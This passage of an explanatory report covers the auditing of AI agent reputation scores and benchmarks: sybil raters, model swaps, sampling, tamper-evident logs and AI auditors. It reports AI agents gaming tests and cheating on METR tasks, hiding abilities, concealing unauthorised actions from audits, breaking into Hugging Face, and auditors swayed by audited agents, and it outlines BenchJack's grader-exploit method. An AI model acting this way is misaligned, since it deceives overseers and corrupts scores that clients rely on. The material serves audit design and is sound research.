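Honest raters might have left the evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each rater on Base had ever sent a payment in the form used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in digital dollars. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. A payment to anyone counted, so a rater could pass without ever having paid the rated agent. But the test misses free services and payments by card or in other currencies, so a rater who failed may still have been a real client, though nothing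 on the ledger supports the rating.

Matching a rating to a particular payment is harder because several agents can share one payment address. Many clients also pay into an escrow account, which holds the money until the agent delivers and then pays an address that may differ from the one in the registry. On Base, 669 ratings included an x402 payment number, and 668 of those payments went into the same escrow account. An auditor would need the escrow's job records to identify which agent each client had hired.

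Tern's marketplace gives every order a job number, so the auditor can check that the client paid, that Tern delivered and that the rating came afterwards. An operator could still fake business by hiring its own agent and getting its payment back minus fees, so the auditor also needs to know who controls the client.

### Checking which model answers

An operator can earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. The agent keeps its name, wallet, web address and ratings. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, service address, wallet authority, permitted tasks and the version of its model or software. An auditor could then test whether the agent matches those details.

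The auditor can test whether an agent uses the model it is supposed to use by sending the same prompts many times to the agent and to a reference copy of that model. One different answer isn't evidence of a different model, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. But if the reference copy chooses a particular answer in 160 of 200 runs and the agent does so in only 100 of 200, the gap of 30 percentage points is about six times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

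A change in the agent's instructions or harness could produce the same gap, so the auditor has to run the reference copy with the same instructions and harness before attributing the gap to the model. The prompts should also look like ordinary jobs, or the operator could send them to the expensive model and everything else to the cheap one. A test in October cannot show which model did a job in March. For that, the auditor needs the operator's logs or the model supplier's invoices.

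Most operators will reasonably want to move an agent to a newer model, but its old ratings then describe work by a different system. A scorer could start a new record after each major change and show the old one beside it, so that clients know which ratings apply to the current version.

Public documents often won't help an auditor identify the model behind an agent. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Leon Staufer and colleagues, 2026) found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 prominent agents it covers, and no information on outside testing for 23. These figures concern safety rather than model identity, but they show how little an auditor can expect to learn from a developer's website, even for well-known products.

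### Finding coordinated raters

Sybil identities are many accounts that one party secretly controls. The ban on self-rating in ERC-8004 is easy to get round: an operator can open a new wallet and rate from there, at a median cost of less than six US cents per rating even on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing where each one got its first money:

1. List every wallet that has rated an agent.
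2. Find the first account that sent each wallet the blockchain's own currency. A new wallet usually needs some to pay transaction fees, so someone has to fund it.
3. Trace the money back to a common source. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group.
4. Join groups across the three blockchains if they have the same funder.
5. Exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), because many unrelated people may receive money through one.
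6. Flag the raters who share a source.

Exchanges can easily cause false flags. Someone who buys currency on an exchange and withdraws it to a new wallet will have the same first funder as thousands of strangers. Exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, which step 5 does not exclude. A platform that gives its users a little currency to start with can cause the same error. Steps 3 and 4 then widen the groups. Xiong and colleagues describe no step for removing exchange wallets.

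The study's own data give some reason for caution about the flags. On Base, the method flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that claimed a proof of payment. Of these 770, 669 quoted an x402 payment number, and Xiong and colleagues traced these numbers to real payments. Only 57 of the 770 were not flagged, so at least 612 of the 669 must have been. Some of the raters may have been genuine customers, but others may have paid their own agents or copied a number from someone else's payment, so this does not prove that the flags were wrong.

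The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding. On BSC, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on the blockchain. Of those 21,863 ratings, 73 per cent gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then made no further transactions. Customers who merely share an exchange are unlikely to behave like this. The Base wallets had received their money through a smart contract, so step 5 would have excluded their funder. Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing the contract's payments back to the account behind them. The six steps can therefore miss coordinated raters as well as flag innocent ones.

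Coordinated ratings can be honest. A company that automatically checks thousands of agents and posts the results from 20 wallets could look much like a group of dishonest raters. Many ratings on Ethereum concern whether an agent is reachable, which a program can measure well. In Liu's data, one wallet wrote 645 of 980 ratings, but Liu states that the dataset's warning flags are not findings of malice. An auditor could count an automated checking service as one rater and check whether its measurements are right.

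An auditor could also measure how often the method flags wallets by accident by running the same six steps on a random sample of wallets that opened in the same weeks but never used the registry. If the steps flag 60 per cent of those wallets, the 59.2 per cent on BSC is no evidence of coordination, and the 90.6 per cent on Base is weaker evidence than it looks. The auditor should then remove known exchange wallets and require a second sign, such as identical scores given to the same agents in the same order. An oversight body with legal powers could ask an exchange whether two wallets belong to one customer.

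### Removing the suspect ratings

Xiong and colleagues deleted every flagged rating and recalculated the scores. This left 24,822 of 28,592 rated agents on Base with no ratings, along with 3,356 of 4,310 on BSC and 247 of 1,559 on Ethereum. Another calculation in the paper puts the shares at 89.4, 72.3 and 15.5 per cent, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but in both calculations the share is highest on Base and lowest on Ethereum.

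The flagged ratings raised some agents' scores and lowered others. On Ethereum, removing them lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points among agents that listed a service and kept some ratings, which were the agents clients were most likely to hire. On BSC, where many ratings were exactly 70, removal raised the median agent's score by about 9 points. On Base, about 11,800 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client could not have learned from the registry what they did or where to reach them.

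An agent that loses all its ratings may still be good, so the scorer should show it as unrated. A score of zero would punish its operator for what strangers did. Some flags will be wrong, so the auditor should rank the agents twice, first without the rater groups that have strong evidence against them, and then without any flagged raters. If an agent keeps its place in both rankings, the doubtful flags don't affect the result. If it loses its place only in the second, the auditor needs better evidence about the doubtful raters before recommending a change.

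The registry's designers can fairly reply to much of this that they never meant it to supply a finished trust score. The trade publication CryptoSlate reports that the specification warns of Sybil attacks on unfiltered summaries and requires anyone who requests a summary to choose which raters to include. In the public discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' proposal, one participant argued that an identity system should not impose a single reputation score, and another argued that one compulsory deposit scheme would not suit the many uses of agents.

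Xiong and colleagues accept that the openness is deliberate, but they object that the envisaged services for judging raters do not yet exist, and that any service built on the registry has to work with the same poorly supported ratings. By September, Shen and colleagues had counted 505,567 ratings from only 21,872 wallets, and one wallet had written every rating on the Gnosis blockchain. The designers' reply therefore justifies the registry, but not a marketplace that averages its ratings and awards contracts on the result. Because such a marketplace does the scoring, an auditor can ask it to justify its choice of raters.

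### The cost of strict identity rules

If new names are easy to get, a bad reputation is easy to escape. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), with strangers who deal with each other repeatedly and can change their names at will. If people trust newcomers fully, a cheat can take the money and return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a record, but this also penalises honest newcomers.

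Suppose an operator can gain $200 by cheating a client and then register a new agent for a few cents. If new agents earn $20 less per job for their first 11 jobs, starting again costs $220, which is more than the operator gained by cheating. An honest newcomer also loses the $220. SwarmScore imposes a similar cost when it holds back the whole payment for an agent with a score of zero.

A refundable deposit would cost an honest operator less in the end, but the operator needs the money up front, which favours large companies. Another approach is to make penalties harder to escape. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's registrations on different blockchains, would keep a penalty on the agent's main identity even after the agent drops the registration that incurred it. An operator could still escape the penalty by opening a new main identity, if doing so is cheap.

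Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person one lasting pseudonym for a given setting, through an intermediary that cannot connect the pseudonym with the person. One operator may have good reasons to run fifty AI agents, so the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, with all fifty agents attached to it.

Publishing the operators' real names would make grouping easier but could do a lot of harm. On a public ledger, a name attached to a wallet reveals the owner's income and business partners, and a client who gave a bad rating might face retaliation. Xiong and colleagues chose not to connect wallets with real people. An oversight body could collect the names in confidence and publish only the number of separate operators and how many agents each runs. Tern's rivals would then learn how many independent competitors they have, but not who Tern's clients are.

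## How many scores to check, and how often

An expert has to re-mark ten ledgers to check one of Tern's monthly scores. At 20 minutes per ledger, that takes more than three hours, and checking 10,000 agents would take over 33,000 hours a month. An auditor can therefore check only a sample, and what the audit can find depends on how many scores are in the sample, which ones they are, and how often the auditor draws a new sample.

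### Random checks

Suppose that a share *p* of all scores is wrong. One random check misses the wrong scores with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one wrong score, this must be no more than 0.05:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1 per cent of the scores are wrong, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 checks. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, the auditor needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answers.

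Financial auditors call this *discovery sampling*, and the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers it in a manual on statistical sampling. The size of the marketplace makes little difference unless only a few scores are wrong. If 20 of 2,000 agents have wrong scores, 277 checks are enough, but if only two do, the auditor has to check 1,553 agents.

According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, an auditor who finds no errors assumes that the true error rate is below the chosen limit. This is a sensible working rule, but if 1 per cent or more of the scores were wrong, a clean sample of 299 could still turn up as often as one time in twenty. Even if the rate is below 1 per cent, a marketplace of 10,000 agents could have 99 wrong scores, including Tern's. The figure of 299 also depends on the experts catching every wrong score they check. If they catch only 80 per cent,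 the auditor needs 373 checks.

If one of the 299 scores is wrong, the auditor knows that errors exist but can say only that their rate is probably below about 1.6 per cent. Measuring a rate near 1 per cent to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 checks.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one item. If 1 per cent of *marks* are wrong and the errors fall at random, nearly 10 per cent of agents with ten jobs have at least one wrong mark. A clean sample of 299 marks is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean sample of 299 agents' full records. The inspector general's office of the US housing department tells independent auditors of programme participants to document the population, the sampling unit, the definition of an exception, the confidence level and the sample size (HUD OIG, 2011). For a scoring system, the definition of an exception matters most, because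 the confidence calculation is not valid if the auditor decides only after seeing the results whether a two-point difference is an error.

### Sampling by value

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents receive 60 per cent of the money. A random sample of 300 agents will contain about three of those 100. If ten of the 100 have wrong scores, the sample has a 26 per cent chance of including any of the ten. The auditor should check all 100 and draw a random sample from the other 9,900.

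Financial auditors work the same way. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, tells them in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. One example is an item that could by itself contain as much error as the auditor will tolerate in total. These items are not part of the sample, so the auditor cannot use the results for the top 100 to estimate the error rate among the rest. Under the standard, one sample is more efficient than another if it meets the same objective with fewer items. Checking the top 100 and 299 others takes 399 checks, whereas a purely random sample would have to include nearly every agent to be likely to cover all of the top 100.

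If payments vary widely among the 9,900 agents, the auditor can sample dollars instead of agents. Suppose the 9,900 share $400,000. The auditor numbers the dollars, picks 299 at random and checks the score of the agent that received each one, so an agent paid $400 is ten times as likely to be picked as an agent paid $40. If all the scores checked are correct, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than $4,000 went to agents with wrong scores.

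Sampling by dollars cannot find an agent that lost its income because of a wrong score. Tern received nothing when it scored 89.5, so this method could not select it. The auditor needs a separate sample of unpaid agents, and should check a larger share of those near the threshold of 90, where a small error can change whether an agent is paid.

### Repeating the audit

Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a persistent error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company with 20 internal controls, one of them faulty. An auditor inspects eight controls and recognises a faulty one 80 per cent of the time, so the chance of catching the fault in one audit is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 per cent. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 1 − 0.68<sup>3</sup>, or 68.6 per cent, as long as the fault persists and the auditor draws a fresh sample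 each time.

Many scoring faults don't last until the yearly audit. Suppose a faulty AI judge gives 12 per cent of agents a wrong score in March, and the marketplace replaces it in April. An auditor who checks 300 scores from December will find none of the judge's wrong scores. If the auditor spread those 300 checks over the year, at 25 a month, the March checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance that runs from time-limited audits to continuous verification.

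Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable under continuous checking, however. An auditor can estimate Tern's true success rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate in 95 per cent of samples. That figure applies to a single calculation, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor recalculates after every job, each calculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. An auditor who stops as soon as the whole interval lies below 90 per cent may well be stopping at one of those misses.

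Recalculating an interval after every result can greatly increase the chance that it misses the true rate at least once. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated this with 200 streams of up to 3,000 results each. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5 per cent of the streams. Part of the failure may come from the first few results, where this kind of interval is unreliable even if checked only once.

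A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that contains the true value at every look with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In the simulation, the sequence that Ameur and colleagues used did so in 99.5 per cent of the streams. The construction works like a series of bets:

1. Take a candidate value, for example that Tern succeeds at 90 per cent of its jobs.
2. Imagine a gambler who doubts this and starts with $1. Each success costs the gambler 5 per cent of the money, and each failure adds 45 per cent. If the candidate is right the game is fair, because 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 1.
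3. In a fair game, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the gambler does reach $20, strike out the candidate.
4. Do the same for every other candidate. The values that remain form the interval.

If Tern's true success rate were 70 per cent, the gambler would typically need about 40 jobs to reach $20. Ameur and colleagues average bets of several sizes in both directions. Their method can also use an AI judge's verdicts if humans check a random sample of them, selected with known probabilities.

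However, the confidence sequence was on average wider than the ordinary interval at the final look. To keep the guarantee for 2,000 agents at once, the gambler has to reach $40,000 instead of $20, which takes about three and a half times as many jobs. The guarantee also holds only if the agent does not change and the tasks are drawn independently. If Tern's operator installs a new model, the auditor has to start a new sequence. An auditor who needs only four looks a year can use a simpler method: fix the dates in advance and use 98.75 per cent intervals, so that the four chances of error add up to at most 5 per cent.

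### Audits and concealment

A dishonest scorer will adapt to the audits it expects. Suppose an audit costs the auditor $1,000 and exposing a violation is worth $10,000. An audit is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 10 per cent, so the scorer can break the rules about that often before the auditor has reason to check. A heavier fine does not change that rate, because the auditor responds by inspecting less often, a result known in the classic theory of inspection as the "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same pattern for one AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it. An oversight body can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance.

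*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) assumes such a commitment. In its model, an AI agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. More frequent audits deter some agents, but those that still take the unauthorised action hide it better, so the auditor may catch a smaller share of them.

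In an example of how this can happen, with invented figures, a scorer can gain $10,000 by inflating a partner's scores, and the fine is $100,000. For $2,000, it can doctor its records so that an audit exposes the violation only one time in five.

| Chance of an audit | Expected cost of cheating openly | Expected cost of cheating and hiding it | Scorer's best choice | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
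| 2% | $2,000 | $2,400 | Cheat openly | 2% |
| 5% | $5,000 | $3,000 | Cheat and hide it | 1% |
| 45% | $45,000 | $11,000 | Obey the rules | – |

Raising the audit rate from 2 to 5 per cent more than doubles the auditor's work and halves the chance of catching this scorer. An oversight body that counted only the violations found could mistake this drop for better behaviour. The extra audits would still deter a scorer with only $2,500 to gain, which would cheat at the 2 per cent rate but obey the rules at 5 per cent.

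The scorer with $10,000 to gain obeys once the audit rate exceeds 40 per cent. This threshold is its gain minus the $2,000 cost of hiding, or $8,000, divided by the expected fine in an audit, which is 0.2 × $100,000, or $20,000. If it could destroy all the evidence for $2,000, the expected fine would be zero, and no audit rate or fine would deter it.

Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be large enough. A large enough penalty is easier to set for an AI agent, whose developer chooses the penalties in its training, than for a company, which can lose only what it owns. Audits of a company's scorer therefore need to be more frequent. If the audited party can spend resources to find out when an audit is coming, audits must happen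 at some minimum rate, however large the penalty.

The model also implies that graders can make cheating less attractive by giving some credit for stopping. If a task has no permitted solution and stopping earns nothing, an agent that can lose only the credit for the task has no reason to stop rather than cheat. Gans and Holden argue that this happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks the agents discussed, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification.

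The working paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. It does not measure how often AI agents hide violations or how they respond to more audits, and it explains the break-in only after the fact. The advice on records is the easiest part to accept, because an auditor needs reliable evidence whether or not the model is right.

### Records that the audited party cannot alter

Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* suggests keeping an agent's logs outside its permissions. The same reasoning applies to the scorer, because a marketplace that can edit its database can edit the evidence against it. Controlled Agency's *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?*, a newsletter article, distinguishes an ordinary log from an audit trail, in which any later change can be detected.

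The marketplace can build such a trail by giving every entry a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. If it later changes Tern's 62 to a 92, that entry's fingerprint and every later one will change. The marketplace could hide this by recalculating the whole chain, so it should also send the latest fingerprint to an outside party each day. Fingerprints can reveal a deletion but cannot restore the missing entry, so the outside party should ideally hold a full copy of the trail. Neither the fingerprints nor the copy will reveal a mark that was false when the marketplace entered it.

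The auditor should draw the sample only after the marketplace has deposited the month's fingerprint, so that the marketplace cannot tidy up the chosen jobs before the auditor sees them.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can read far more records than a human auditor. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and might have made mistakes it had not caught. One model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

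Hall and Thompson then tested several models as auditors on transcripts that humans had labelled. With the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80 per cent of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Two other models refused to audit the transcripts.

If an AI auditor detected wrong scores as well as the best models detected hidden abilities, and 100 of 10,000 scores were wrong, it would flag 80 wrong scores and 495 correct ones. Experts who checked all 575 flagged scores would find 80 errors, whereas checking 575 scores at random would find about six. But the AI would miss the other 20 wrong scores, so experts should also check a random sample of the unflagged scores.

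False alarms also take up experts' time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that partial investment in AI monitoring can overload enforcement instead of deterring violations. When human reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors more useful for estimating how common a problem is than for catching every case. These estimates are less reliable when errors are rare. In the example, most flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. If the true rate were 4 per cent instead of 5, the same 575 flags would mean that about 2.3 per cent of scores were wrong, not 1 per cent.

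AI agents can also help a human auditor decide what to test. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping agent, with and without AI assistance. With assistance, the average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and the average number of kinds of attack each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. As a group, the students covered every kind of attack with or without assistance.

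The students decided what counted as a success, and the AI's verdicts may have influenced them. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the students chose the same failure category in 96 per cent of those cases. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports unchanged. To get an independent human verdict, the auditor should have the expert record one before seeing the AI's.

The audited agent can influence an AI auditor as well. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a trial in which an AI auditor read the audited agent's reply before completing its report. The auditor changed its verdict to compliant in one case in eight. The trial was informal, but it is a good reason to keep the first verdict on file and have a person review any change.

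Financial regulators already hold auditors responsible for the software they use. The PCAOB (2024) amended its rules to reduce the risk that auditors who rely on technology-assisted analysis will sign a report without enough evidence. For AI auditors, Park and colleagues recommend recording the version of each auditing agent and its instructions, and testing the agents periodically. Otherwise, when an agent finds fewer errors, it may be unclear whether the scores improved or the agent changed.

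*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a result by the economist David Rahman that deliberately induced violations can keep a monitor honest. Similarly, an oversight body can plant wrong scores among the records it gives to an AI auditor. If the AI catches all of 59 planted errors, the discovery sampling formula lets the oversight body be 95 per cent confident that the AI catches at least 95 per cent of errors of that kind. The oversight body has to restart the test after every change of model or instructions, preferably with new errors.

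## Checking the tasks and tests behind a score

After the auditor draws a sample of scores, someone has to check whether the grader marked the work correctly. Many scoring systems grade with an automatic test, a program that checks finished work for certain properties. Suppose Tern's marketplace replaced its AI judge with such a test. The program might check that every payment in the ledger has an invoice number beside it, and that the final total matches an accountant's figure.

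Such a test can reject good work or pass bad work. If it also required a file name that the client never mentioned, it would reject correct ledgers. If Tern had matched payments to the wrong invoices, the ledger would still pass because the total would be right. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of good work it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad work it fails. The auditor needs both figures because a test that passes everything has perfect sensitivity but catches no bad work.

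### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems. For each one, an agent receives a report of a fault in a real open-source program and has to change the code to fix it. The benchmark then runs two groups of hidden tests on the changed code. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass on the original code, and a correct fix keeps them passing, so a failure there means the agent broke something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

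OpenAI released this set in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and filtered out those with faulty tests or descriptions. The filter missed a good many. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

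- In 49 problems, the tests enforced a detail that the description never specified. One required a function with a particular name, although a correct fix did not need it.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, while the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other seven had various faults.

The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 59.4 per cent of the 138 it examined and 16.4 per cent of the full 500. The higher rate does not apply to the full set, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. Tests that reject correct work can cause such failures, so faulty tests were bound to be more common among the 138. The other 362 problems probably have few tests that reject correct work, because o3 passed them consistently. They could have many tests that pass bad work, which an audit of failures was unlikely to find.

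Even 82 faulty problems matter a lot near the top of a ranking. If no agent could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the leading agents would be competing over only a few problems.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). In another review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the whole set is broken.

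This estimate is easier to apply to the whole set, because the filter was run on every task. But the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the count leaves out any faults the filter missed in the other 445. Engineers could have also checked a random sample of those. OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so the company has an interest in which benchmarks the industry trusts.

The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the 731 tasks, or about 587. The AI agents judged only 531 tasks sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 that they called broken. Some of these had tests too weak to reject incomplete work, a fault the agents found in about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. For the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix, or the agents may have been wrong to call the task broken.

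### Tests that pass bad work

An agent can also pass by interfering with the test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack to find out how many benchmarks allow this. It directs an AI coding agent through three stages:

1. Map how the benchmark works, including where the grader reads anything that the scored agent could have changed.
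2. Search the code for eight known classes of flaw.
3. Write a program that gets the highest possible score without solving any task, and run it through the benchmark's official procedure.

A program that does no real work should score close to zero, so its result is easy to check. It may use only the information and actions available to an agent in an ordinary run.

BenchJack got a near-perfect score on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. On the tenth, AgentBench, fewer than 90 per cent of tasks were affected. BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Some let an agent influence the grader, for example because both run in the same environment, the grader accepts results that the agent could have altered, or the agent has permissions it doesn't need. Others give the agent access to the answers. In a third group, the marking is too loose because the grader accepts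 a vague text match, skips a necessary check, or uses an AI judge that can mistake the agent's answer for instructions.

Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the damage, because dozens of single-task flaws may hardly change a score, while one flaw that affects every task makes the benchmark unreliable.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four were better designed to begin with. After three rounds of repair and attack, fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks on each were still vulnerable, and none were on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Where the agent and the grader shared an environment, repairing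 the code did little, and the designers would have to separate the two.

A zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack. The high figures don't show that real agents cheated to get their scores, and an auditor has to read the records of their runs to find out whether they did. Wang and colleagues cite a model called IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's own history, and without them its score would be about 61 per cent.

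### Credit without evidence

Some agents get marks for work they never did, without trying to cheat. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each in *OmniStepBench*. An AI judge marked all or part of the work in 4,096 of the 9,218 runs. The researchers wrote simple rules to flag any of these runs that had a positive score but little sign of activity, such as no saved file or no tool use. A second AI model then read the full record of each of the 182 flagged runs, and the researchers set the score to zero in 143 cases where it found no support for the marks.

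In 86 of the 143 runs, the agent repeated itself until it ran out of room and left the task unfinished. In 26, the judge read the correct answer in its own marking guide and credited the agent with it. In another 20, the agent wrote text that looked like a command but did nothing. One such agent named the right disease in a question about an author's death but never saved the required answer file, and the judge still gave it full marks. The remaining 11 runs had malformed output or ran out of time.

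This is a clear case of differential error, because some models were affected much more than others. The 12 models that ran on the researchers' own hardware accounted for 124 of the 143 cases. The error rate was about one in ten judged runs for these models and about one in 150 for the 30 commercial models. But the local models also had a small working memory, which may have caused many of the loops.

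Human experts also scored 100 of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.098 on average, and the corrected scores by 0.049. The method checks only positive scores, so it cannot find work that deserved credit and got none. It also cannot detect when the judge overrates work the agent actually did, which requires a comparison with human verdicts. But an auditor can apply it to every run with little effort, because a program can check whether a required file exists.

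### Leaked tasks

A model may have seen the tasks and their answers during training. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, which many developers use to train their models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. An AI judge rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the details itself. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to do so.

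OpenAI did not publish the share of problems that each model had memorized, so the experiment cannot show how many points the leak added to scores. An auditor also should not conclude that a model never trained on a task just because it fails to recite it, since training on a task can help a model even if it cannot repeat the text.

Faulty tests can help expose a leak. If a test requires a name that appears nowhere in the description, an agent that keeps choosing that name has probably seen it before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it. Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse, because a test that rejects correct work will still pass an agent that remembers the original fix.

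To estimate the size of the effect, the auditor can have experts write new tasks of the same kind and compare the scores. A drop could mean the new tasks are harder, so the comparison should include a model trained before the old tasks became public. If the suspect model's score drops much more than that model's, a leak is the likely reason. Keeping tasks private helps only if models also can't access the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

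### How to score an agent that cheats

When a scorer catches an agent cheating, how it counts the attempt can affect the agent's score more than anything the agent did honestly. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human would need for the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not mean how long the model can keep running.

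METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of this in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The same runs gave three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
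| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The remaining data did little to limit how high the estimate could go, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

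Whether cheating counts as success also affects the ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. It would probably have come first if the cheating had been counted as success.

The same choice could decide whether Tern wins a contract. Suppose Tern broke the rules to earn its 97, by copying a finished ledger that the client had left in the folder by mistake. If the marketplace lets the 97 stand, Tern's average for the month stays at 90.3. If the marketplace counts the job as a zero, the average falls to 80.6. If it discards the job, Tern's average on the other nine is 89.6. If Tern repeats the job without the finished ledger and gets 95, it averages 90.1 and wins the contract.

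Counting cheating as failure makes sense when clients use the score to see how often an agent does the job within the rules. It may understate what the agent can do, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It also deters cheating only if detection is good. Suppose cheating always passes the test, but the scorer catches 70 per cent of cheats. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a hard task honestly would then pass 30 per cent of the time by cheating.

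Discarding the tasks an agent cheated on is the hardest option to defend. Agents may cheat most on tasks they cannot solve, so the remaining tasks would be the easier ones. An agent that solved six easy tasks and cheated on four hard ones would get a perfect score. The checklist by Wang and colleagues warns against a similar practice, leaving failed or crashed tasks out of the total without saying so.

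Rescoring gives the best estimate of honest ability, but someone has to close the loophole and pay for the new run. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well an AI model can improve another agent by training its model and rewriting its harness, uses a partial version of rescoring. An AI agent checks the full record of each run, and the researchers confirm every violation it flags. If a run cheated, they put the original, untrained model into the submitted harness and score that combination, so the score includes any gain from the harness but none from the training. This would not work if the harness contained the answers. Of the 75 runs with one of the two starting models, 53 produced a system without an integrity issue, so a rule like this can affect many scores.

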